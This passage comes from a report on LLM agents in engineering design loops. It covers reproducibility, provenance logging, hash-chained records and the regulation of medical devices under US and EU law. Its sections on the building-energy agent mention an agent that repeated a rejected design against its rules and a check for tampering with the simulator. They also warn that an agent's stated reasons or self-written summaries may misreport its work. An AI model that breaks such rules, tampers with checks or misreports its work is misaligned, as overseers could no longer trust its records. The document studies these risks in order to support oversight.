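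Human review can still be useful despite the low detection rates. In the Python study, people fixed 28 of the 71 programs with silent defects, all of which had passed the automatic checks. A company that relied on those checks alone would have released all 71. The comparison favours people because the researchers chose defects that the checks would miss, but those are the defects for which a company needs a reviewer.

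The study also suggests how reviewers could do better. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence that exposed it, but in only 2 of the other 36. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice may explain part of the rise.

A company could therefore require each reviewer to name one way the design might fail that the loop didn't test, and to have someone test for that failure before signing off. A reviewer who asked about bending in the aluminium beam could find the sag using only the deflection formula.

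## Must a design run be repeatable, or is a record enough?

A reviewer who wants to know how a loop arrived at a design can run the loop again or read a record of the original run. An investigator faces the same choice when a part fails a year after its release. Supporters of repeatable systems want the first option to be available, and the draft of Annex 22 demands deterministic models in critical manufacturing. Whether a loop can meet such a demand depends on what "reproducible" means, because people use the word for at least four things:

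| Term | What engineers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Call the model again with the same inputs and compare every step | Whether the loop behaves identically |
| Replay | Step through the stored outputs without calling the model | What happened in the original run |
| Fresh runs | Start the loop over several times and compare the final designs | How reliably the loop finds a good design |
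| Retest | Evaluate the finished design again | Whether its score holds up |

A loop can reach the same design in separate runs even if it can't repeat any one run exactly. In the building-energy study by Buonanno and colleagues, all ten runs with Opus 5.5 ended at the same cheapest design, although some needed many more simulations than others to get close to it. Six of the ten Sonnet 5.5 runs and one of the ten Haiku 5.5 runs also ended at that design.

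Researchers define repeatability and reproducibility differently. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), repeatability is how similar in meaning the answers are when exactly the same question is asked many times, and reproducibility is how similar they are when it is asked in five different wordings. Similarity of meaning may suit the study's questions about bird flu, but it would be a poor test for a design loop. "Make the beam 20 mm high" and "make the beam 26 mm high" mean nearly the same thing, but the 20 mm beam exceeds its stress limit.

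### Why the same request gets different answers

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then reads its own output before writing the next token, so one different choice can change everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a model call in a formula that simplifies to

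Y = D(P(S), R),

where S is the text the model reads, P(S) the probabilities it computes, D the procedure for picking tokens and R the state of the random-number generator. If all of these stay the same, so does the output Y. Users can try to fix R by sending a seed, a number that sets the generator's starting point. They can also set the temperature, which controls how much chance matters. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so R no longer matters.

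In practice, answers still vary at temperature 0 because the probabilities change slightly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. The same set of requests would always produce the same output, but users can't control who else is using the server.

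*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences in the last digit can change the chosen token only when the two best candidates are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent might therefore reduce a beam's height in every run, but set it to 26 mm in some runs and 27 mm in others.

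*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the provider can also update a model without changing its name. Temperature 0 isn't always available either. The lowest setting OpenAI allowed for gpt-5-mini at the time was 1. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a request to "mistral-large-latest" came back with the same label, which doesn't show which version answered. Once a provider retires a hosted model, customers can't rerun anything that used it.

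A design loop's results can also vary for reasons outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, changed files and timeouts among the things that fixing the random seed can't control. Even the simulation's results can vary, as the stent's scores did with each new mesh.

### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

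An LLM's wording can change between runs without changing the result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) repeated four requests to an LLM judge at temperatures 0 and 1. The text differed between calls, but none of the four verdicts changed. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a 1,540-question memory test at temperature 0 differed by at most 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs of the same test, also at temperature 0.

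Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six LLMs from 2024 and 2025 as agents, ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The temperature was 1, as in ordinary use. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the LLMs.

| What Yagubyan compared between runs | Result |
|---|---|
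| Order of tool calls (1 = always identical) | 0.87 |
| Values passed to the tools (1 = always identical) | 0.69 |
| Final text | identical in under 5% of comparisons |

Yagubyan found that tasks on which an LLM called its tools in a consistent order had a success rate of 90.2%, against 61.2% for the rest. Consistency in the values passed to the tools made no measurable difference to success, probably because many of the variations were equivalent, such as "Alice" and "alice". In a design loop, however, the values an agent passes to its simulation are the design parameters, so changing one changes the part. Vague requests also made the values less consistent (0.52, against 0.72 for clear requests), so a precise specification probably helps to stabilise a loop.

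Small differences compound over a run. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a simple upper bound: if no single decision repeats with a probability above κ, the chance that all L decisions in a run repeat is at most κᴸ. For a run of 100 steps:

| Chance that each step repeats | Chance that the whole run repeats |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The Feynman answers show the same effect. The most common version appeared 78 times in 1,000, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. Yet if all the tokens so far match, the chance that the next one also matches is more than 99.5% on average.

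Once two runs differ, engineers learn little from comparing later steps, because the model is now receiving different inputs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, repeated some agent runs on a hosted model and found that 52 of 56 calls had diverged from the original run, leaving about one comparable call per run.

### What it takes to make a run repeatable

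Sending a seed is the easiest way to try to make a run repeatable, but the least reliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four resulting pairs of answers matched. The service may have ignored the seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly.

Running an open-weight model on one's own server also prevents silent updates and retirement. But the company has to buy or rent the hardware and can't use models available only as a service, such as the one that designed the stent.

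Batch-independent computation removes the rounding problem by making the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. Thinking Machines Lab used it to get 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt. In a speed test with a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds. That delay would hardly matter in a loop like the stent's, where each simulation takes two hours. Answers may differ again if the hardware or software changes, so the company would have to keep the same type of processor and the same program versions for as long as it wanted to be able to repeat the run.

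Even then, something outside the model may vary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this by replacing the LLM with a fixed script and using simulated tools that failed at random, 5% or 20% of the time. They saved the state of the system partway through a run, restored it and let the script continue. The restored run departed from the original in 9 of 24 test cases at the 5% failure rate and 20 of 24 at the 20% rate, although the saved files were identical and both runs used the same seed. The files didn't include how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference.

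Five copies restored from the same files always agreed with one another, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the system was repeatable. To show repeatability, a rerun has to match the original run, not just another rerun. The differences from the original run didn't change any task's final grade, though, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked.

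*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making deterministic LLMs a goal at all. The two Sonnet runs that got stuck on a needlessly expensive building design give one reason to be cautious about that goal. If a company had made either run repeatable, it would have got the same design every time, with no sign that most other runs did better.

### What the record should contain

A provenance record shows which inputs, model versions, tools and people produced each design and decision. An outsider should be able to reconstruct a decision from it without asking the people involved:

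| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plan, fixed before the run | Requirement, objective, limits with tolerances, budget, stopping rule, and who approved them |
| Versions | Model name in the request and in the reply, provider, settings, versions of the simulation and other tools, time of each call |
| Exchanges | Every prompt, reply and tool call in full, with its source |
| Candidates | Every design, including those that failed to build, broke a limit or scored badly |
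| Results | The output files exactly as the software wrote them |
| People | Every change, approval and refusal, with the person's name and the evidence they saw |

The plan should cover more than the objective and the limits. Before the stent agent's first call, Starostina and colleagues also fixed the model, the opening message, the tools, the budget, the spending caps and the questions to be answered. The plan should also state when engineers may repeat a run. *Separating Engineering Reasoning from DEXPI Serialization in LLM-Based Greenfield Surface-Process Design* (2026), a study of gas-storage plants, ruled out retries that depended on the result. Without such a rule, a company could run a loop ten times and keep only the record of the best run.

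The record should state which settings are unknown. For the lottery study, the researchers logged the model name they requested, the model name returned, and a three-minute window for all the calls. They sent no temperature or seed, and they recorded the providers' default settings as unknown. If they had left those fields blank, readers couldn't have told whether the settings were unknown or someone had forgotten to record them.

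The source of each message can change what the model does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who showed LLMs the same wrong statement either as the model's own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. The models openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to another source. A transcript that merges all the messages into one text would hide their sources.

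Failed candidates help readers judge how much of a success was luck. Ventura (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, finds that studies of AI-designed antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids) are strongest when they report every peptide tested, because the failures show how much laboratory work the AI saved. Similarly, readers who know that the winning design in a closed-loop run was the best of 20 similar candidates can allow for the upward bias in its score.

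Someone also has to turn on recording before the run. *Distribird* (2026) describes a statistical tool that can save every prompt, reply, search and document request in a run, but this feature is off by default.

### One entry, for the beam

This is how the record might describe the third round of the aluminium beam example, with a made-up model name and settings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and round | Beam 1, round 3 of 3 |
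| Requirement | Carry 1,000 N at the free end; 0.5 m long, 30 mm wide, aluminium |
| Objective and limit | Smallest cross-section; greatest stress at most 150 MPa; both fixed before round 1 |
| Model | "model-a-1102" in request and reply; temperature 0; seed 7; other settings unknown |
| Input | Full prompt in file 3a, including the results for 20 mm and 30 mm |
| Proposal | Reduce the height from 30 mm to 26 mm |
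| Stated reason | Stress is inversely proportional to the square of the height, and 111 MPa leaves room |
| Prediction before the evaluation | 148 MPa |
| Evaluator | Stress = 6FL/(bh²), version 1; no other checks |
| Result | 147.9 MPa; 780 mm² |
| Outcome | Meets the limit; smallest valid cross-section so far |
| Human changes | None |
| Approval | Pending |

An investigator can confirm the stress by hand from this entry. The evaluator field also shows that nobody calculated how far the beam bends, which explains how the sagging beam could be chosen. Rerunning the model would at best reproduce the 26 mm and 148 MPa, and the investigator would learn nothing more about the sag.

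### A standard way to link the entries

A pile of entries becomes much more useful when software can follow the links between them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a family of documents called PROV for this purpose in 2013. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. W3C's *PROV-DM* sets out the underlying scheme:

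| PROV term | Meaning | Example from round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing, such as a file or a design | The prompt, the 26 mm design, the stress result |
| Activity | Something that happens over a period of time | The model call, the stress calculation, the approval |
| Agent | Someone or something that bears responsibility | The LLM agent, the engineer, the company |

In PROV, an agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Standard relations connect entities, activities and agents. The model call *used* the prompt, the 26 mm design *was generated by* the model call, and the call *was associated with* the LLM agent. The prompt contained the results of round 2, so anyone can trace the winning beam back through the 30 mm design to the original requirement.

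PROV predates LLM agents and has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool use and each model call behind it as activities. It links each model call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name, provider and temperature. Once programmers add a marker to each tool's code and route its model calls through a wrapper, software captures these details automatically.

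Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics model predicts how different control settings would affect the coming layers, another program scores the predictions, and an LLM chooses a setting. Each choice influences the next, so a mistake on one layer can spread through the part. With the linked record, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the decision, prompt and sensor reading behind it, or find every later layer that a bad decision affected. The evaluation was preliminary because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

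The links show what the agent used, but not how well. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares PROV with what agent records need. Relations such as *use*, *generate* and *derive* carry over unchanged. PROV has no direct way to express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because this depends on their content. For example, PROV can record that the LLM agent read "111 MPa" before calling the beam safe, but somebody still has to judge whether that value means the beam is safe.

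### The building-energy agent's logs

Buonanno and colleagues built their loop around git, a program that stores successive versions of files. The agent edits one file containing the design. After each simulation, a script outside the LLM keeps or rejects the new design and saves it in git with its outcome. The script also saves every return to an earlier version. A separate table lists the parameters and result of every trial, including designs that failed to meet the building's demand.

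The agent keeps its own decision log. Before each simulation, it has to write down what it will change, why, what effect it expects and which alternatives it considered. It adds the outcome afterwards, so a reader can check the earlier prediction against the result. The researchers treat the script's files as reliable and the agent's as possibly wrong.

That separation made it possible to explain the two Sonnet runs that got stuck. In one, the agent reduced the heat pump from 800 to 750 kW in its thirteenth experiment, and the simulation showed a cooling shortfall of only 2.3 kWh over the year. The agent blamed the building's peak cooling demand and wrote that 800 kW was the minimum size. But the peak is 664 kW, which a 750 kW pump can supply. The shortfall occurred because the same pump also had to heat water in some hours. Once the design included other sources of heat, a 700 kW pump was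 enough. A rerun would have been a poor way to find this mistake, since eight of the ten Sonnet runs didn't get stuck.

The logs also have gaps, because the script left out seven simulations in which the agent hadn't changed the design. The agent was instructed not to read or alter the simulator, but no technical restriction kept it from accessing those files or any others. The researchers checked the session transcripts and git history and found no tampering with the simulator or the scripts, although in one run the agent had repeated a rejected design against the rules. Outsiders can't repeat the simulations unless the researchers agree to share the building's data, which are private.

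### Stated reasons may not be the real ones

An agent's stated reason for a design choice can be false about the world, like the claim about the heat pump, and a reader can often discover this from the results. It can also misstate why the agent made the choice, and a reader can't tell whether it does by reading the record.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a transcript can show what happened before a decision, but not which of those events caused it. They want researchers to test causal claims by restoring a saved state from the middle of a run, changing only the part of the history that supposedly mattered, letting the agent continue, and comparing the result with continuations from the unchanged history. In one experiment they cite, Liu and colleagues replaced earlier rounds of a repeated cooperation game with invented friendly ones. One LLM's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%,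 so the history influenced its choices.

The shuffled-results test on the stent agent follows the same idea, but it would need many more continuations to support a firm conclusion, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. Such tests also require engineers to restore the agent's state faithfully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp know of several research teams that already continue runs from a saved or rebuilt state, but they know of none that reports how often the restored run matches the original.

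Most companies won't run such experiments for every design, so they should keep the stated reasons only as claims to be checked.

### Altered, lost and unreadable logs

Software can protect a log with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The gas-storage study kept every generated file unedited and published a list of hashes. Such a list offers little protection if the same person can change both the files and the list, so each entry can also include the hash of the one before it:

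hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ),

where H is the hash function. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. Git links its versions in this way. If the company also sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as an auditor, it can't rewrite the history without being caught. Nor can an agent with access to the log.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash, not that its entries are true or complete. The saved states in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment had matching hashes but still behaved differently, because the files lacked a relevant piece of information. Hashes also can't restore deleted files, so the company needs a second copy where the agent can't reach it.

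A complete log can be too long to read. The 3D printer may print thousands of layers, each with its own sensor data, predictions, prompt and decision. A short index helps. It should have one line per candidate, giving the change, the result and a link to the full entry. Ordinary software should write the index, because a summary by the agent could leave out the agent's own mistakes. The complete log is still necessary. The building-energy agent worked from a shortened history that left out details such as equipment efficiencies, so an investigator needs the full table to see what happened, as well as the shortened version to see what information the agent had.

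Logs can also contain things a company can't publish. A prompt may reveal an unreleased product, and the exoskeleton loop would record its wearers' speech and pictures of whatever was in front of them. Distribird removes sensitive keys from its logs automatically. A company can publish a shortened record with a hash of the complete one, and show the complete one to an inspector in confidence. The inspector can then use the hash to confirm that it is the same record. Even the company can't see some information, such as any hidden instructions that the model's provider adds.

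### Which form each purpose needs

| Purpose | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a design | A retest, in a better simulation or a physical test |
| Finding out how a faulty design got approved | A replay from a complete record |
| Claiming that a loop works well | Fresh runs, with every result reported |
| Claiming to know why the agent made a choice | Repeated continuations from a saved state, with one thing changed |
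| Testing a change to the software around the LLM | A replay that feeds the stored LLM answers to the new software |
| Letting a model act on products with no later check | Exact reruns, and evidence that the repeated answer is right |

When the loop produces a finished drawing, a complete record of the run and a retest of the design are enough. Repeatability matters more for the evaluation than for the run. Engineers still have to allow for some variation in the evaluation, so the plan should set a tolerance for the retest, as the stent study did for its scores.

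The company also needs to define success before it makes fresh runs. All ten Haiku runs came within 1% of the cheapest building design, but only one reached it exactly, so the success rate could be reported as 100% or 10%, depending on the definition. Even if all ten runs succeed, the company can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is at least 74%, because an agent with a 74% success rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

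Exact reruns matter most when nobody checks the individual decisions, as with a camera that accepts or rejects vials on a production line. Such a system can use a small, fixed model, which is much easier to make repeatable than an LLM agent. A loop that adjusts a product during use falls in between. Its LLM's output can vary as long as deterministic software keeps every new setting within a pre-approved range and records each change.

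## Which legal duties reach the loop?

The law requires some of the records and reviews in a design loop and leaves others to the company. Which ones it requires usually depends on whether a rule governs the finished product, the software the company uses to design it, or an AI system that becomes part of the product.

The motorised hip frame from Wagh's thesis could fall under all three. Suppose a company sells it as a medical device in the United States and the EU. An agent in its design office shaped the aluminium bracket that joins each motor to the hip belt, using a finite-element simulation to evaluate its designs. The finished frame also contains the loop that adjusts the strength and timing of the motors' assistance while the wearer walks.

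### Design controls for the frame

ISO 13485 is the international standard for quality management systems at medical device companies, the procedures and records they use to control their work. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has incorporated the 2016 edition since 2 February 2026, which makes it binding in the United States. Its design rules apply to all devices except some of the simplest. In the EU the standard is voluntary, but companies usually follow it to meet the quality-system requirements of the Medical Device Regulation.

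| Design control | What the manufacturer must do | Example for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Approve requirements that are complete, unambiguous and free of conflicts | Loads on stairs and in a stumble, maximum weight, years of use |
| Outputs | Approve specifications that people can check against the inputs | Drawing, alloy and tolerances |
| Review | Assess the design at planned stages and record who took part | A meeting before anyone makes a sample |
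| Verification | Show that the outputs meet the inputs, by planned methods with set criteria | Load tests on sample brackets |
| Validation | Show that representative products suit their intended use | Patients walking in frames from the first production run |
| Changes | Judge how much a change matters, then review and approve it before use, with new tests where appropriate | A thinner bracket, a year after launch |
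| Design file | Keep the records that show all this | Requirements, test reports, approvals |

The agent's rounds fall between the approved inputs and the approved outputs. A good simulation result in the last round doesn't automatically count as verification, because the manufacturer has to plan its verification methods and acceptance criteria. If the plan names that simulation and justifies relying on it, the result can be part of the evidence. The sagging aluminium beam would have broken the rules earlier, because its inputs were incomplete. The manufacturer is responsible for completing them, whatever software proposes the shape.

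ISO 13485 doesn't define when a revision becomes a design change. When the FDA published the previous version of its rule in 1996, it said that manufacturers didn't have to record every change they considered in the very early stages, but had to document all design changes after the review that approved the initial inputs. An agent usually starts work after that review, so a strict reader could count every round as a design change.

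It seems more natural to treat a candidate as a proposal until the company adopts it. On that reading, replacing an adopted bracket with the fourteenth candidate is a design change, but the 13 rejected candidates are not. Relaxing the weight limit halfway through because no candidate can meet it is also a design change. A company that keeps the whole session log is safe on either reading, and the log costs almost nothing to store.

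After launch, every new bracket goes through change control, and the company must decide whether the change needs a new FDA submission. A new personal setting within the validated range arguably doesn't count as a change.

The FDA's 2026 rule dropped an explicit safeguard for human review, the requirement for at least one reviewer with no direct responsibility for the design stage under review. ISO 13485 has no such requirement, but it does call for reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist personnel. It also requires staff whose work affects quality to be competent through education, training, skills and experience. An agent could prepare material for such a review, but it seems unlikely to count as a participant.

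### Validation of the design software

ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality management system before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with an effort proportionate to the risk. According to FDA guidance from 2002, the validation duty in the older US rule covers software that automates device design. A company would therefore struggle to argue that its bracket agent is exempt.

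The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends how to carry out such validation. It replaced a September 2025 version in February. The guidance is final but doesn't bind manufacturers, who may meet the underlying duty in another way. Under its approach, which goes back to a 2022 draft, a company defines what the software is for, asks whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, chooses tests to match the risk, and keeps a record. Informal testing with a short note may be enough where the risk is low, while riskier software needs written test cases with expected results.

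Applied to the bracket, this separates the parts of the loop:

| Software | What a failure could do | Reasonable effort |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, if every final design undergoes load tests | Waste simulations and samples | A few trial sessions, including one with impossible requirements |
| The simulation, if it only ranks candidates | Send a poor candidate to the load test | Comparison with textbook problems |
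| The simulation, if it replaces the load test | Let a weak bracket reach a patient | Documented comparison with measured brackets over the full range of shapes |

As in the aviation and car standards, an independent check of a tool's output lowers the demands on the tool itself. The check also makes an LLM's varying answers manageable. If the company defines the agent's purpose as proposing candidates for evaluation, it has to show that the surrounding software builds, simulates and reports every proposal correctly, but not that the agent proposes the same bracket every time.

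Unannounced updates to a rented LLM are harder to deal with, and a duty to revalidate "as appropriate" doesn't settle how to do so. Rerunning a few standard tasks every month would be sensible for an agent whose designs all undergo a load test.

### Does the EU AI Act cover an in-house design agent?

The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. An LLM agent that proposes brackets also fits the Act's broad definition of an AI system. So the agent is covered unless an exemption applies.

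The Act has two exemptions for research, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces their text. One exempts AI systems, AI models and their output if their developers made them and put them into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's agent for finding new battery molecules might qualify. The bracket agent probably wouldn't, because it exists to produce a commercial part.

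The other exemption covers research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market or go into service. It covers work on an agent but not the agent's own design work, so the company may rely on it to build and test its bracket agent only until engineers start using the agent to design brackets for sale. According to AI Act Explorer, product-oriented research on AI has the same cut-off. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* mentions "prototyping activities" in its summary of the exemption, meaning prototypes of AI systems rather than brackets. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, so trials of the frame's own AI on patients in everyday surroundings would need separate legal grounds.

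Being covered by the Act makes little difference to the bracket agent, because the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is on the Act's list. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams and sorting job applications. Designing mechanical parts is not on the list.

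The bracket agent stays in the design office, so it is not a component of the frame. On an ordinary reading of the text, it therefore isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the company to log its rounds or assign anyone to oversee them. The company must still support its engineers' AI literacy, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the digital omnibus, it need not guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level. Some transparency duties may also apply, for example if the agent interacts with people who might not realise that it is AI.

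The answer could change if the agent were connected to frames in use. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that sent new control settings directly to patients' frames would fit that description much better than one that gives an engineer a drawing. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

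### The AI inside the frame

The loop that adjusts the frame is part of the product. The frame may need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. If it does, the remaining question is whether the loop is a safety component.

The omnibus narrowed that term. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, whatever its purpose. A manufacturer might describe the hip loop as user assistance or convenience, since it makes walking more comfortable. But help that arrives at the wrong moment on a staircase could make the wearer fall, so the loop would probably be high-risk.

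Once the duties apply, the system must record events automatically throughout its life, and its provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For the frame, useful entries would include each request, change of setting and rating. These logs cover how the AI operates, not how an agent designed the metal parts. A separate requirement for technical documentation covers the design process. The documentation must describe how the provider developed the AI system, including its use of third-party tools, so it would cover an agent that wrote the frame's control code.

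The human-oversight duty requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it safely. It doesn't require someone to approve every adjustment. A clinic that uses the frame must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Having a physiotherapist set the permitted range and giving the wearer a stop button might satisfy both requirements. Under the Act's provision on closed loops, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale must also reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the inputs for later operation. The exoskeleton's bandit could have this problem because it learned from ratings of settings it had chosen.

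None of these duties applies yet. The timetable in force in December 2026 is:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions and AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added by the omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
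| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The omnibus postponed the last two dates, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. If the company lawfully sells one frame of a model before August 2028, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that plans to change its loop every few months can't rely on this exemption for long.

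A frame maker that rents its vision-language model will also need a written agreement with the vendor covering information, technical access and other assistance. The omnibus keeps this duty even for vendors that release general-purpose models under an open-source licence. The duty may ease the problem of undocumented models that drug makers face under draft Annex 22, but it doesn't entitle the frame maker to all the information it might want.

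Medical devices may later move to a separate regime. The omnibus has already moved machinery, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, confirms. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would move devices too. The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the wider reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members have a commercial interest in keeping independent assessments, warns that exemptions from the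 Act could create new risks for patients.

### Design records in court

Suppose a bracket cracks on a staircase and the wearer breaks a wrist. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies if a company placed the product on the market or put it into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and national courts will apply them.

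To hold the company liable, the wearer has to prove that the frame was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, so a company that followed every design control still has to pay if the bracket was defective, unless one of a few defences applies.

The wearer needs evidence that is in the company's files. The directive deals with this in two steps. First, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter for a session log of several thousand pages.

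Second, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The wearer shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The wearer shows that an obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the wearer to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

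A design record can help either side. If it shows that the company tested the bracket for ten years' worth of steps and that the cracked bracket had carried four times the permitted load, the company can use it to contest the claim. If it shows that 14 candidates were tested under a steady load and none under repeated loading, the wearer's expert will point to the missing test. The company could hardly argue that nobody could have known of the risk, because engineers have long known about metal fatigue.

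A company that keeps no record still faces legal risk. The disclosure duty covers only evidence the company has, so a court may not be able to presume a defect merely because a log never existed. But the company would have little evidence to rebut the other presumptions, and a missing design file would breach its duties as a device maker. It should also keep the record for much longer than the AI Act's six months, because claims can generally arise until ten years after the individual product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

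The new directive also treats software and digital manufacturing files, which contain what a machine needs to make an object, as products. A company that sells an agent's bracket design as a file for 3D printers could therefore be liable for the file. The LLM's vendor is less directly connected to the bracket. A model inside the frame may be a component, and its maker can be liable for it, but an agent that only proposed the bracket's shape doesn't become part of the bracket.

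### Engineers who seal drawings

For buildings and bridges, much of the responsibility falls on a named person. US states license professional engineers, who seal the drawings that permit offices require. An engineer who seals the drawings for a roof truss takes professional responsibility for the design, whether a person or software drew it. State laws generally require the engineer to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it.

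Reading the final report of a 25-round session may not be enough for an engineer to sign the design. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control". An engineer could show control over an agent's work by setting the loads and limits, approving the evaluator, and checking the final truss with a separate calculation. In 2024 the society's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who had given AI-assisted plans only a cursory review, and the plans lacked required safety features. The board accepted the use of AI in drafting but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. The board's opinions are advisory, but state licensing boards can suspend a licence.

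These duties often don't apply to manufactured products. Many states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products, so the hip frame may go on sale without an engineer's seal. The competent reviewer then has to come from the manufacturer's quality system.

### Binding rules, guidance and gaps

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it apply to the bracket agent? |
|---|---|---|
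| FDA quality rule, including ISO 13485 | Binding | Yes, to its designs and to the software |
| FDA software assurance guidance | Final, not binding | Yes, as one way to validate it |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Binding | Yes, to the company's support for its staff |
| AI Act, logging and human oversight | Adopted; binding for devices from August 2028 | No, but probably to the loop inside the frame |
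| Commission guidelines on high-risk AI | Draft, not binding | They may help to classify it |
| Product Liability Directive | Applies through national law to products marketed after 9 December | Indirectly, through disclosure of its records |
| State engineering licence laws | Binding | Only if an engineer has to seal the design |

Few of these rules address agents specifically. The omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess, but the list creates no new duties for users of agents. ISO 13485 dates from 2016 and does not specify how many rejected candidates to keep, how often to repeat a run or what to do when a vendor replaces a model without notice. A company has to answer those questions in its own procedures, and an inspector can then hold it to them because the standard requires manufacturers to follow the procedures they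 write.
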